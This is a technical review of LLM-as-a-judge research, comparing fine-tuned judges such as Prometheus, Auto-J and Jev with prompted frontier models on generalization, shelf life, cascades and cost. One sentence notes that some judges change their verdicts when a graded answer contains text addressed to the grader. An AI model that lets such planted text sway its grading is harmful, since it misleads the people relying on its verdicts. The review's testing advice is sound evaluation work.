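A user may want a judge to consider only one quality, such as factual accuracy or safety. Huang and colleagues tested judges on this task using HaluEval (invented facts in answers, summaries and dialogues), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and SALAD-Bench (safety comparisons). They ran Auto-J and Prometheus twice, once with the original, general prompt and once with a prompt that named the quality to judge.

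Naming the quality in the prompt made almost no difference on HaluEval and ToxicChat. Auto-J's accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, and Prometheus's fell by 1 to 4 points. Prometheus's accuracy on HaluEval was close to chance with either prompt. Huang and colleagues infer that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

Their SALAD-Bench result contradicts this, because naming the quality raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J, a 13B model from 2023, may have failed on HaluEval because it couldn't spot the invented facts, whatever the prompt asked for. GPT-3.5 did no better (57.5% against Auto-J's 58.3%). Auto-J is also an odd choice for testing whether judges follow stated criteria, since its developers deliberately left criteria out of its training prompts. The failure is more damaging to Prometheus, whose developers trained it on 1,000 rubrics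 so that it would follow new ones.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran a similar test on Prometheus 2. They asked judges to detect eight kinds of content, including illegal instructions, personal information, text that could harm a brand, and answers that contradict a reference. Prometheus 2 7B gave unexpected results with any custom prompt, so they used its developers' prompt. Even then it scored below Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of the same size, on every task except detecting personal information.

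The comparison is a little unfair to Prometheus 2. Qwen2.5 is newer than Mistral 7B, the model on which Prometheus 2 is based, and a general Mistral 7B model performed too poorly in the study's first round to advance. Some of the gap may therefore come from the base model rather than the judge training. Biskupski and Kleber suggest two more causes: the yes/no verdict, which Prometheus 2 was not trained to give, and the lack of the reference answers it is designed to use. The evidence is also thin, since one person labeled all 534 items. But anyone who picks Prometheus 2 because it accepts custom criteria will probably meet the same conditions, and Qwen2.5 7B needed no special handling.

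### Wrong answers that look good

LLMBar has four adversarial parts, in which the worse answer is usually the more polished one. On these parts, the fine-tuned judges from 2023 picked the better answer in 17% to 47% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. On the natural part, taken from ordinary preference data, the fine-tuned judges scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

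Scores this far below 50% suggest that the judges consistently preferred the more polished answer, although tie verdicts may also have lowered the scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges rely on surface quality, which is probably true of these four. But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning caused this, because they didn't run the untuned base models on the same pairs. Zeng and colleagues had also kept mainly the pairs that fooled ChatGPT-based judges, so a judge such as PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts, would probably do especially badly on them.

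### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues offer one explanation for all these failures, which is that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". To test it, they trained three new models on each of the four judges' data sets:

- A 7B Vicuna model that writes its verdict as text, like the original judges.
- The same Vicuna model with its text output replaced by a layer that outputs only a class or a score.
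- DeBERTa, an older type of model about 20 times smaller, which reads at most 512 tokens and can't write text.

Each column shows the results on the test set that belongs to the training data.

| Model | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released judge | 82.4% | 69.0% | 53.6% | 0.86 |
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.85 |
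| DeBERTa, classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the generative judges on three of the four tests. Huang and colleagues attribute its failure on the fourth, Auto-J's, to the many items longer than 512 tokens. On PandaLM's test, DeBERTa's F1 score was 9 points lower than the generative Vicuna judge's, probably because DeBERTa gave one of the verdicts too rarely, which accuracy doesn't show.

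The inference is that the ability to write a critique or follow an instruction contributed nothing to the generative judge's score, because a classifier that can do neither scored as well. The generative judge must therefore have learned what the classifier learned, a mapping from features of the training data to labels. That would explain why it fails when the format, prompt or criterion changes.

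Equal scores are weak evidence that models judge in the same way. DeBERTa's score shows that a model can pass these tests without understanding instructions, but not that Vicuna passes them in the same way. The models' errors are better evidence. On the Prometheus test, each of the three models' scores correlated at about 0.83 with the target scores. If their errors were independent, the models' scores would correlate with each other at about 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. They actually correlated at between 0.95 and 0.98, so the models made largely the same mistakes, probably because they had picked up the same features of GPT-4's synthetic answers.

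The most direct test is to change a suspected cue and see whether the judge's accuracy falls. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this with judges that locate the faulty step in a log of an AI agent's actions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B on 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, and always tested them on tasks left out of training. The fine-tuned judges found the faulty step in 99.7% to 100% of logs, while GPT-4.1, with only a prompt, found it in 58.8%.

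A reader can find the error in each of these logs without understanding the log, because the benchmark's developers inserted the error and the agent's written reasoning stopped right after it. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A simple word-count classifier that reads each step in isolation finds it in all 311 cases.

Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself. The fine-tuned 1.5B judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the fine-tuned 8B judges lost 31 and 36. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning lost 4.5, and no prompted judge lost more than 9. This matches what Huang and colleagues' theory predicts, in models two years newer. It also shows that flawed training data caused the losses, since the judges learned an accidental shortcut in the data.

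The evidence therefore supports the claim that a judge trained on one format, with one prompt and data that contains shortcuts, works only under those conditions. This is narrower than the claim that fine-tuned judges are classifiers. Developers can remove the first two restrictions by varying the training data, as with Prometheus 2's two grading formats, FARE's five tasks and JudgeLM's reference drop. These changes don't remove shortcuts, and Prometheus 2's results on content detection suggest that training on two formats doesn't prepare a judge for a third.

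Tests of more recent judges have had mixed results. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that models trained for judging, including the 70B versions of Skywork-Critic and the Self-Taught Evaluator, didn't consistently beat general models across four benchmarks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that M-Prometheus 3B has less than half the inconsistency of its base model (0.245 against 0.530), with improvement in all five categories tested. However, a judge can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

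### Answers from newer models

A judge trained in 2025 on answers from 2024 models will soon grade answers from models that didn't exist when its developers collected the data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects a judge's performance. It uses two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR (40,000 competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from 14 fields).

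The researchers sorted nine answer-writing models into a weak group and a strong group. On the mathematics problems, models in the weak group, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, while those in the strong group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. Each test pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, and the weak and strong sets use the same questions. They then trained judges from three base models on critiques from GPT-4o, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) or both. No judge graded answers from its own base model.

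The table gives consistent accuracy on mathematics questions that were not in the training data, in percent. Guessing gives 25%.

| Base model | Training | Trained on weak: weak answers | Trained on weak: strong answers | Trained on strong: weak answers | Trained on strong: strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
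| | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures from these columns. Write $J_w$ and $J_s$ for judges trained on weak and strong answers, and $\text{Acc}_w$ and $\text{Acc}_s$ for accuracy on weak and strong answers:

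$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_s(J_w) - \text{Acc}_w(J_w)$$
$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_s(J_s) - \text{Acc}_s(J_w)$$
$$\text{BackCompatibility} = \text{Acc}_w(J_s) - \text{Acc}_w(J_w)$$
$$\text{CompatibilityShift} = \text{Acc}_w(J_s) - \text{Acc}_s(J_s)$$

FutureProof was negative in all nine cases. Judges trained on weak answers lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points when they graded strong ones. Singh and colleagues read this as a failure to generalize to new models, but the untrained base models lost about as much, between 2.7 and 4.7 points. The average loss was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the base models. Most of the drop therefore seems to reflect that strong models' answers are harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler. (The base models scored only 28% to 41%, close to guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.)

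RefreshAdvantage is the better measure of how a judge's age affects its accuracy, because it compares two judges on the same test. Training on strong answers instead of weak ones raised accuracy on strong answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. BackCompatibility, the corresponding change in accuracy on weak answers, ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points and averaged about −1. The match between training and test answers therefore matters, since better training material alone should have raised accuracy on both. Switching to newer answers lowers accuracy on the old ones only slightly on average.

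CompatibilityShift supports the same conclusion. Untrained models and judges trained on weak answers were all more accurate on weak answers, while eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers were more accurate on strong ones.

The paper also claims that larger judges gain more from fresh data under DPO, but the gains under DPO alone show no advantage for size: 7.0 points for Llama 8B, 4.3 for Ministral 8B and 4.4 for Mistral 24B. The paper attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B trained with DPO, but its table of raw scores lists that gain for Ministral 8B trained with both methods.

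On MMLU-Pro, where the results cover only the two Mistral-family base models, the losses on strong answers were smaller, at 0.1 to 1.8 points, as were the gains from fresh data, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Training on weak answers still greatly improved the judge's performance on strong ones. Mistral 24B, trained with both methods on weak answers, scored 65.2% on strong answers, against 38.0% before training. The training method also mattered more than the age of the data, since switching that model from SFT to DPO added 19 points on the same answers. The weak group's models date from June to October 2024, and the strong group's from September 2024 to March 2025. That gap is narrower than the one between a 2024 judge and today's frontier models, so anyone still using such a judge on their answers would probably see losses at least this large.

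### New requests

Huang and colleagues tested their four judges, which had been trained only on single requests, on MT-Bench, where each request has a follow-up question. The judges agreed with the human votes on 49% to 55% of items, compared with 67% for GPT-4. Two people agree on only 63% of first-turn votes when ties count, so the practical limit is well below 100%, but the judges were still clearly behind GPT-4.

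Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new answers to questions seen in training with their accuracy on new questions from the same source. On mathematics, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 cases, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. The largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, was for Mistral 24B trained on strong answers with both methods.

The base models' accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two sets of questions, so the sets were about equally hard and training caused the drop. The judges had probably memorized some of the correct results. Mistral 24B lost the most accuracy with every method, as one would expect if larger models memorize more.

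If a question appears in both training and test data, even with different answers, the measured accuracy will be several points too high. Developers can avoid this by splitting their data by question rather than by pair. A team that grades the same 500 questions every week can gain accuracy by training its judge on those questions, as long as it doesn't expect the same accuracy elsewhere. The new questions in this study were of the same type as the old ones. A change of subject is a bigger shift, and a change of language is bigger still.

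### Retraining from scratch or continuing

Singh and colleagues also tried updating a judge with less compute, by taking judges trained with DPO on weak answers and training them for one more pass on strong answers. Each table cell lists consistent accuracy on weak answers, then on strong answers.

| Base model | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 / 33.9 | 40.1 / 37.2 | 39.6 / 40.9 |
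| Ministral 8B | 56.4 / 54.9 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 57.2 / 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6 / 65.4 | 66.8 / 66.1 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

On strong answers, judges retrained from scratch scored about 4 points higher than judges updated by continued training, for all three base models. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that continued training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. The paper's figure plots values near zero for two of the models and labels them as the remaining benefit of retraining, but these values match the updated judge's accuracy minus the old judge's. They therefore show that continued training hardly helped for those two models.

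The updated judges are more balanced between weak and strong answers, as the paper reports, but for the two Mistral-family models this is mainly because they got worse on the weak ones. The comparison with judges trained from the base model isn't quite even, because those judges had three passes over the strong answers. A longer update, or one that mixes old and new answers, might do better, but on this evidence retraining from the base model is the safer choice.

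### A test procedure

Testing should start with a baseline set of about 500 items in the judge's own format, using its original prompt and requests that don't appear in its training data. Later tests should then change one thing at a time. If several things change at once, it's impossible to tell which one caused a drop in performance. This happened when Prometheus 2 had to give an unfamiliar kind of verdict without the reference answers it is normally given.

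| Set | How to build it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Grade the home pairs by scoring each answer separately, or the reverse | Accuracy below that of the untuned base model |
| Prompt | Reword the prompt three ways and request one new output format | Unreadable output, or many more changed verdicts than in a repeat run |
| Criterion | Collect pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more polite, and ask about each quality in turn | The same answer wins both times |
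| Surface | Collect pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished | Accuracy below chance |
| Answer writer | Have the newest models answer the home requests, and label the results | A larger drop than the base model's |
| Request | Collect types of request missing from the training data, including multi-turn ones | A larger drop than the base model's |

The base model is there to separate a harder test from a worse judge. With $J$ for the judge's accuracy and $B$ for the base model's, the drop that training is responsible for is roughly

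$$D = (J_{\text{home}} - J_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{home}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

In Wu and colleagues' safety test, the supervised judge's score fell by 40.1 points when the format changed and the base model's rose by 0.3, so $D$ is 40.4. $D$ is 3.3 for the judge trained with reinforcement learning. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics test, Ministral 8B with DPO has a $D$ of −3.1, because the base model's score fell more than the judge's. $D$ is unreliable if the base model scores close to chance on the home set.

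A small classifier trained on the same data, with the answers but not the request as input, is a useful additional check. If its accuracy on the in-distribution test set is close to the judge's, the data contains shortcuts, and the judge's accuracy on that set is weak evidence that it grades well.

Detecting a small drop in accuracy requires a large sample. With 500 pairs in each set and an accuracy near 80%, the difference between two sets has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Sets of that size are large enough to detect a collapse like the ones after a change of format, but not the 3- or 4-point losses in the shelf-life study, which used 2,500 pairs per set.

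The answer-writer test is the one to repeat whenever the team starts grading a new model. If the judge and its base model both do worse by a similar amount, the answers have become harder to judge, and a stronger base model may help more than fresh data. If the judge's results fall further than the base model's, by more than the margin of error, the team should collect labeled answers from the new models and retrain from the base model. The team should then keep using the old test set to check that the new judge still grades the old answers well. Until the new judge is ready, the team can pass the items on which the current judge is least confident to a stronger model, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

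## Fine-tuned judges compared with prompted frontier models

Developers of fine-tuned judges have claimed since 2023 that small models trained to grade can match the strongest general models. Singh and colleagues write that many people now prefer fine-tuned judges to prompted frontier models because they perform better at a smaller size and are less prone to common biases. Whether that is true depends on the frontier model used for comparison, and frontier models have improved faster than the judges.

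### The early parity claims

The best-known claim is for Prometheus, whose scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. Each item came with a detailed rubric and a reference answer, so the judge didn't have to infer what a good answer looked like. The test had only 45 items, which gives the 0.897 correlation a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.94, so it was too small to show which judge was better.

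The claim for JudgeLM rests on its agreement with GPT-4, its teacher model, and no judge can score higher than its teacher on such a test. PandaLM was tested against human labels and scored about 7 points below GPT-4.

Later claims, such as those for SFR-Judge, Lynx and GLIDER, used GPT-4o as the baseline, which turned out to be a poor judge of difficult answers.

### JudgeBench in 2024

Tan and colleagues ran ten fine-tuned judges and a range of prompted models on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. Their scoring rule is strict about contradictory verdicts, so random guessing would score about 25%.

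| Judge | Type | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned | 25.1% |
| JudgeLM 33B | Fine-tuned | 35.7% |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned | 36.6% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 40.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Fine-tuned | 53.4% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Fine-tuned | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Prompted | 80.9% |

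Much of the fine-tuned judges' failure had little to do with reasoning. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and JudgeLM 7B contradicted itself on 60% of pairs. Both accept at most 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. A version of Prometheus 2 with extra training gave 246 unusable verdicts, such as "10/10" when it had to choose between A and B.

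Fine-tuning still helped when the base model was the same. Skywork-Critic beat prompted Llama 3.1 by 12.6 percentage points at 8B and 5.1 at 70B. Prometheus 2 7B also did far better than a prompted Mistral 7B, but Mistral was a weak baseline because it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts with one prompt and called a tie in 618 with another.

The prompted models in the table first wrote their own solution and then compared the answers with it. Those trained to reason at length gained the most from this. A year later, J1 70B and FARE-20B had also been trained to reason, but they scored 60.0% and 64.3%, still well below o3-mini.

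### Decision models and frontier judges in 2026

Subramanian ran the most complete recent comparison, testing 14 decision models against four generative judges on eleven benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 and one setting of GPT-5.6 reasoned before answering, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off answered directly. All four generative judges received the same grading rules as the decision models and returned only a verdict and a probability.

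The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, with reference | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | | | | | | |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (27B) | 81.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 3.8 |
| Clef (27B) | 76.0 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 13.2 |
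| pplx-flash 1.2 (4.5B) | 70.0 | 91.4 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 83.4 | 4.1 |
| Clef-flash (9B) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 83.1 | 9.3 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 57.3 | 80.2 | 5.8 |
| **Used through a hosted service** | | | | | | |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 3.0 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 91.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 2.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 1.9 |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 6.7 |
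| d1 | 77.6 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 3.1 |
| DReX v2.0 | 77.4 | 90.9 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 83.7 | 6.0 |
| Span-02 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 82.7 | 10.2 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6 | 91.1 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| DReX v1.5 | 69.1 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 81.8 | 11.2 |
| **Prompted generative judges** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7 | – | 91.4 | 88.5 | – | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1 | – | 89.6 | 87.8 | – | 3.8 |
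| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | – | 87.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | – | 74.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 5.6 |

Subramanian lists open weights for five of the 14 judges. Jev is closed, and the other eight are listed under their providers' terms for hosted use. The best open model, pplx-decider, scores within about 3 points of GPT-5.6 without reasoning on JudgeBench and LLMBar, but it trails the judges that use reasoning by 12 to 14 points on JudgeBench.

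On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the 14 decision models and the two generative judges tested all scored between 80% and 86%. Using a frontier model therefore helps little in predicting which answer people will like. Frontier models have a larger advantage on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, where the best decision models reached 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 reached 81.3% without reasoning and 82.7% with it.

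Subramanian calls five of the decision models, including pplx-decider, "statistically indistinguishable" from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but they may not be as good as GPT-5.6. On RewardBench 2, pplx-decider scored 6.4 points lower, and the difference was not significant because the sample had only 300 items and the test corrected for 130 comparisons.

Jev, DReX-Max, d1-ultra and d1 had lower calibration errors than every generative judge, but the reasoning judges' figures come from fewer benchmarks. Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a judge is right. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, reflects both calibration and accuracy, and lower is better. Opus scored 0.061, and Jev scored 0.119.

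Some fine-tuned judges and some prompted frontier models change their verdicts when an answer contains text addressed to the grader, so anyone grading untrusted text should test for this.

#### How the older judges compare

These JudgeBench scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Subramanian averages the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, while Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as errors. If there are no ties, the score under Tan and colleagues' method is the average accuracy over the two orders minus half the share of verdicts that flip. For Kev-4B that is 63.3 − 38.6/2, or 44%. The same calculation gives about 55% for Haiku, 80% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 93% for Opus.

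By this measure, Kev-4B does worse than the 8B Skywork-Critic from 2024, which scored 53.4%. Pplx-decider's strict score must be at least 73%, because only 7.7% of its verdicts flipped. This puts it ahead of FARE-20B, the best of the 2025 judges discussed above. Opus leads FARE-20B by nearly 30 points.

### The effect of a reference answer

When given a reference answer, 11 of the 14 decision models scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench, close to the reasoning judges. GPT-5.6 wrote the reference answers with reasoning turned on, and the decision models only had to check whether a response's final answer matched. GPT-5.6 therefore did the harder task of answering the question, so these scores measure the two models combined.

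Jev with a reference also scored 3.3 points below Opus, the best judge working alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.1 points. Subramanian does not consider the difference significant after correcting for multiple tests.

References help only when a question has a single, checkable answer. On RewardBench 2, 11 of the 14 models did better with a checklist of yes/no questions than with a reference. On the benchmark's precise-instruction tests, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

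### What training added to a 4B model

Subramanian ran Kev-4B and its public base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, through the same interface, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of training. Training raised accuracy from 49.9% to 71.8% on LLMBar and from 60.9% to 66.6% on JudgeBench, but lowered it from 60.7% to 57.3% on RewardBench 2. It also cut calibration error from 20.4 to 5.8 points, which made the model's probabilities much more usable.

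A fairer comparison is with Qwen3.5-4B, the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions. Without reasoning, it scored about the same as Kev-4B's checklist on four of five benchmarks and 13.8 points lower on LLMBar. On JudgeBench, it scored almost as high with reasoning as GPT-5.6 did without it. On difficult questions, letting a small general model reason helped more than training it to give quick decisions.

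### A prompted 14B model with no judge training

Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models each mark 64,824 solutions as right or wrong. The best was Phi-4, a 14B open model from Microsoft, which judged 89.55% of solutions correctly with only a prompt. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%. Combining the verdicts of three judges added only 0.06 points.

The task was much easier than JudgeBench, which helps explain the higher figure. The judges had the correct answer in the prompt, and a program labeled the solutions by comparing final answers. Where such a program works, there is little need for a judge. Many of the solutions were also correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so a judge that marked everything correct would score about 89% on that part.

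The result also doesn't carry over to grading quality. When the same judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4 came ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21, and Phi-4-Reasoning came first, with 0.57. The reference scores came from two larger models, so these correlations measure only agreement with other models. The study is good evidence that a team doesn't need a fine-tuned judge to compare final answers with known ones. It included no fine-tuned judges, so it can't show whether training a judge would have helped.

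### Together AI's claim to have beaten GPT-5.2

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model, scored 62.63% on a held-out part of RewardBench 2, compared with 61.62% for GPT-5.2. Together AI sells fine-tuning and hosting for open models, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

The test had 297 items, so the scores correspond to 186 and 183 correct verdicts. A three-item lead is too small to show that one judge is better. Even if the judges differed on only three items, and the tuned model got all three right, coin tosses would favor the same model on all three a quarter of the time. If they differed on more items, the same lead would be even less significant.

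Other results in the report weaken the claim further. Qwen3 235B also scored 62.63% without tuning, and dropped to 61.28% after it. Tuning may have helped GPT-OSS, which improved from 57.91%, but it didn't reliably produce better judges.

The scoring rule matters too. Together AI ran each pair in both orders and counted ties as failures:

| Untuned judge | Chose the better answer | Chose the worse answer | Tie |
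|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 172 | 57 | 68 |

GPT-5.2 chose the worse answer least often. Without the ties, its accuracy is 81%, against 75% for each of the other two.

The setup also shows signs of a problem. The judges averaged 10% on Focus, one of the two largest categories. The company attributes this to the subjectivity of the task, but in Subramanian's tests, Kev-4B got 93% of the Focus items right and Haiku 88%.

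Together AI's training method was also unusual. It used direct preference optimization on 5,407 pairs of answers to user requests, which teaches a model to write better answers. The sample training pair contains no grading. The result is therefore closer to a retuned general model prompted to judge than to a fine-tuned judge.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A team can combine judges through routing, also called a cascade, in which a cheap judge grades every item and a stronger one regrades those the first graded with low confidence.

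Huang and colleagues proposed this for fine-tuned judges in 2024 under the name CascadedEval, with GPT-4 as the stronger judge. They calculate confidence from the token probabilities of both the fine-tuned judge and the base model it came from. Entropy is a common way to reduce such probabilities to one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to its two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0.29 bits. At 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so the item would go to the stronger judge. Huang and colleagues report that this method made fine-tuned judges more accurate and cost less than sending every item to GPT-4, with no loss in performance.

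Entropy can fail as a confidence signal when averaged over a long text. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found average entropies below 0.001 bits in three of four families of small models, with no difference between correct and incorrect answers. Those models were answering questions, not grading, but a developer should still check that a judge's confidence signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

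#### Results from 2026

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues used Jev as the first judge and passed the pairs on which its confidence was low to GPT-6. Jev's confidence was the probability of its verdict, averaged over both orders of the pair. On pairs where this confidence was at least 0.9, Jev and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate, at 94.7% and 94.4%. With a confidence threshold fixed in advance, the cascade passed 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

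The cascade saves less on harder pairs. On pairs from two new sources, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. Jev's confidence was also less reliable on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

Li and colleagues tried eight cheap or open models as the first judge. Only Jev stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both RewardBench and JudgeBench while saving at least 30% on each. Subramanian later got good results with an open model, using Opus as the second judge:

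| First judge | Benchmark | First judge alone | Cascade | Opus alone | Sent to Opus | Cost relative to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17% | 21% |
| pplx-decider | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 41% | 43% |
| pplx-decider | RewardBench 2 | 81.1% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 6% | 8% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 78.2% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 80% | 83% |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 65.3% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 67% | 70% |

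On RewardBench 2, the threshold sent too few items to Opus because Subramanian had set it on a small sample that happened to be easier for Kev-4B than the test items. Li and colleagues address this problem by choosing the threshold based on a cautious lower estimate of the cascade's accuracy. With about 100 labeled items, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

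*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports cost savings of 49% to 81% from cascades that score educational assessments. Its thresholds come from the same data as its results, so a real application would probably do somewhat worse.

### The cost of grading 100,000 prompts

The following costs are Subramanian's prices per judgment multiplied by the number of judgments. The first six rows are for one pair of answers per prompt, at the lengths found in JudgeBench. The last four are for choosing the best of 16 answers to questions with one correct answer.

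| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Kev-4B in both orders, at Jev's price | 66.6% | $18 |
| One pair | Haiku 5.5 | 69.9% | $29 |
| One pair | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | $329 |
| One pair | Kev-4B with a GPT-5.6 reference | 88.0% | $447 |
| One pair | GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.4% | $676 |
| One pair | Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7% | $1,333 |
| Best of 16 | Haiku 5.5 | 75.7% | $270 |
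| Best of 16 | Jev with a GPT-5.6 reference | 90.8% | $510 |
| Best of 16 | GPT-5.6, reasoning | 91.2% | $8,270 |
| Best of 16 | Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.6% | $13,080 |

A reference saves a lot of money when many answers share it. With 16 answers per prompt, Jev with a reference costs about one sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning and is nearly as accurate. With one pair per prompt, the reference makes up almost the whole cost, and the saving is only a third.

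For a cascade, the cost of grading $N$ items is roughly

$$C = N\,(c_1 + e\,k\,c_2)$$

where $c_1$ is the first judge's cost per item, $c_2$ is the second judge's average cost, $e$ is the share of items passed on, and $k$ allows for those items costing more than average. In Li and colleagues' main test, passing on 31% of the pairs cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for all of them, so $k$ was about 1.3. They put GPT-6 at $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, or $1,218 for 100,000, and at that price the cascade would cost about $500.

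The saving looks smaller compared with a cheaper strong judge. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 on their public benchmarks, at half the price. In Subramanian's JudgeBench results, a cascade from Jev to Opus was right on 92.3% of pairs and would cost about $830 per 100,000, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.4% and costs $676. On LLMBar, however, the cascade from pplx-decider to Opus was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 with reasoning and would cost about $88 rather than $180.

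Running an open model locally avoids these fees but requires hardware and time. Subramanian measured 0.70 seconds per request for Kev-4B on a laptop. At that speed, it would need about 39 hours to judge 100,000 pairs in both orders. Qwen3.5-4B with thinking, at 117 seconds per judgment, would need 135 days to judge them in one order. A server would be much faster, but reasoning would still take far more computing time.

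### Overlap between benchmarks and training data

A judge's score is inflated if its training data included the test items or very similar ones. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the best model scored 97%. Some items in that part come from PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematics solutions that many developers use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues didn't test for overlap, and the score may be high because the items are easy.

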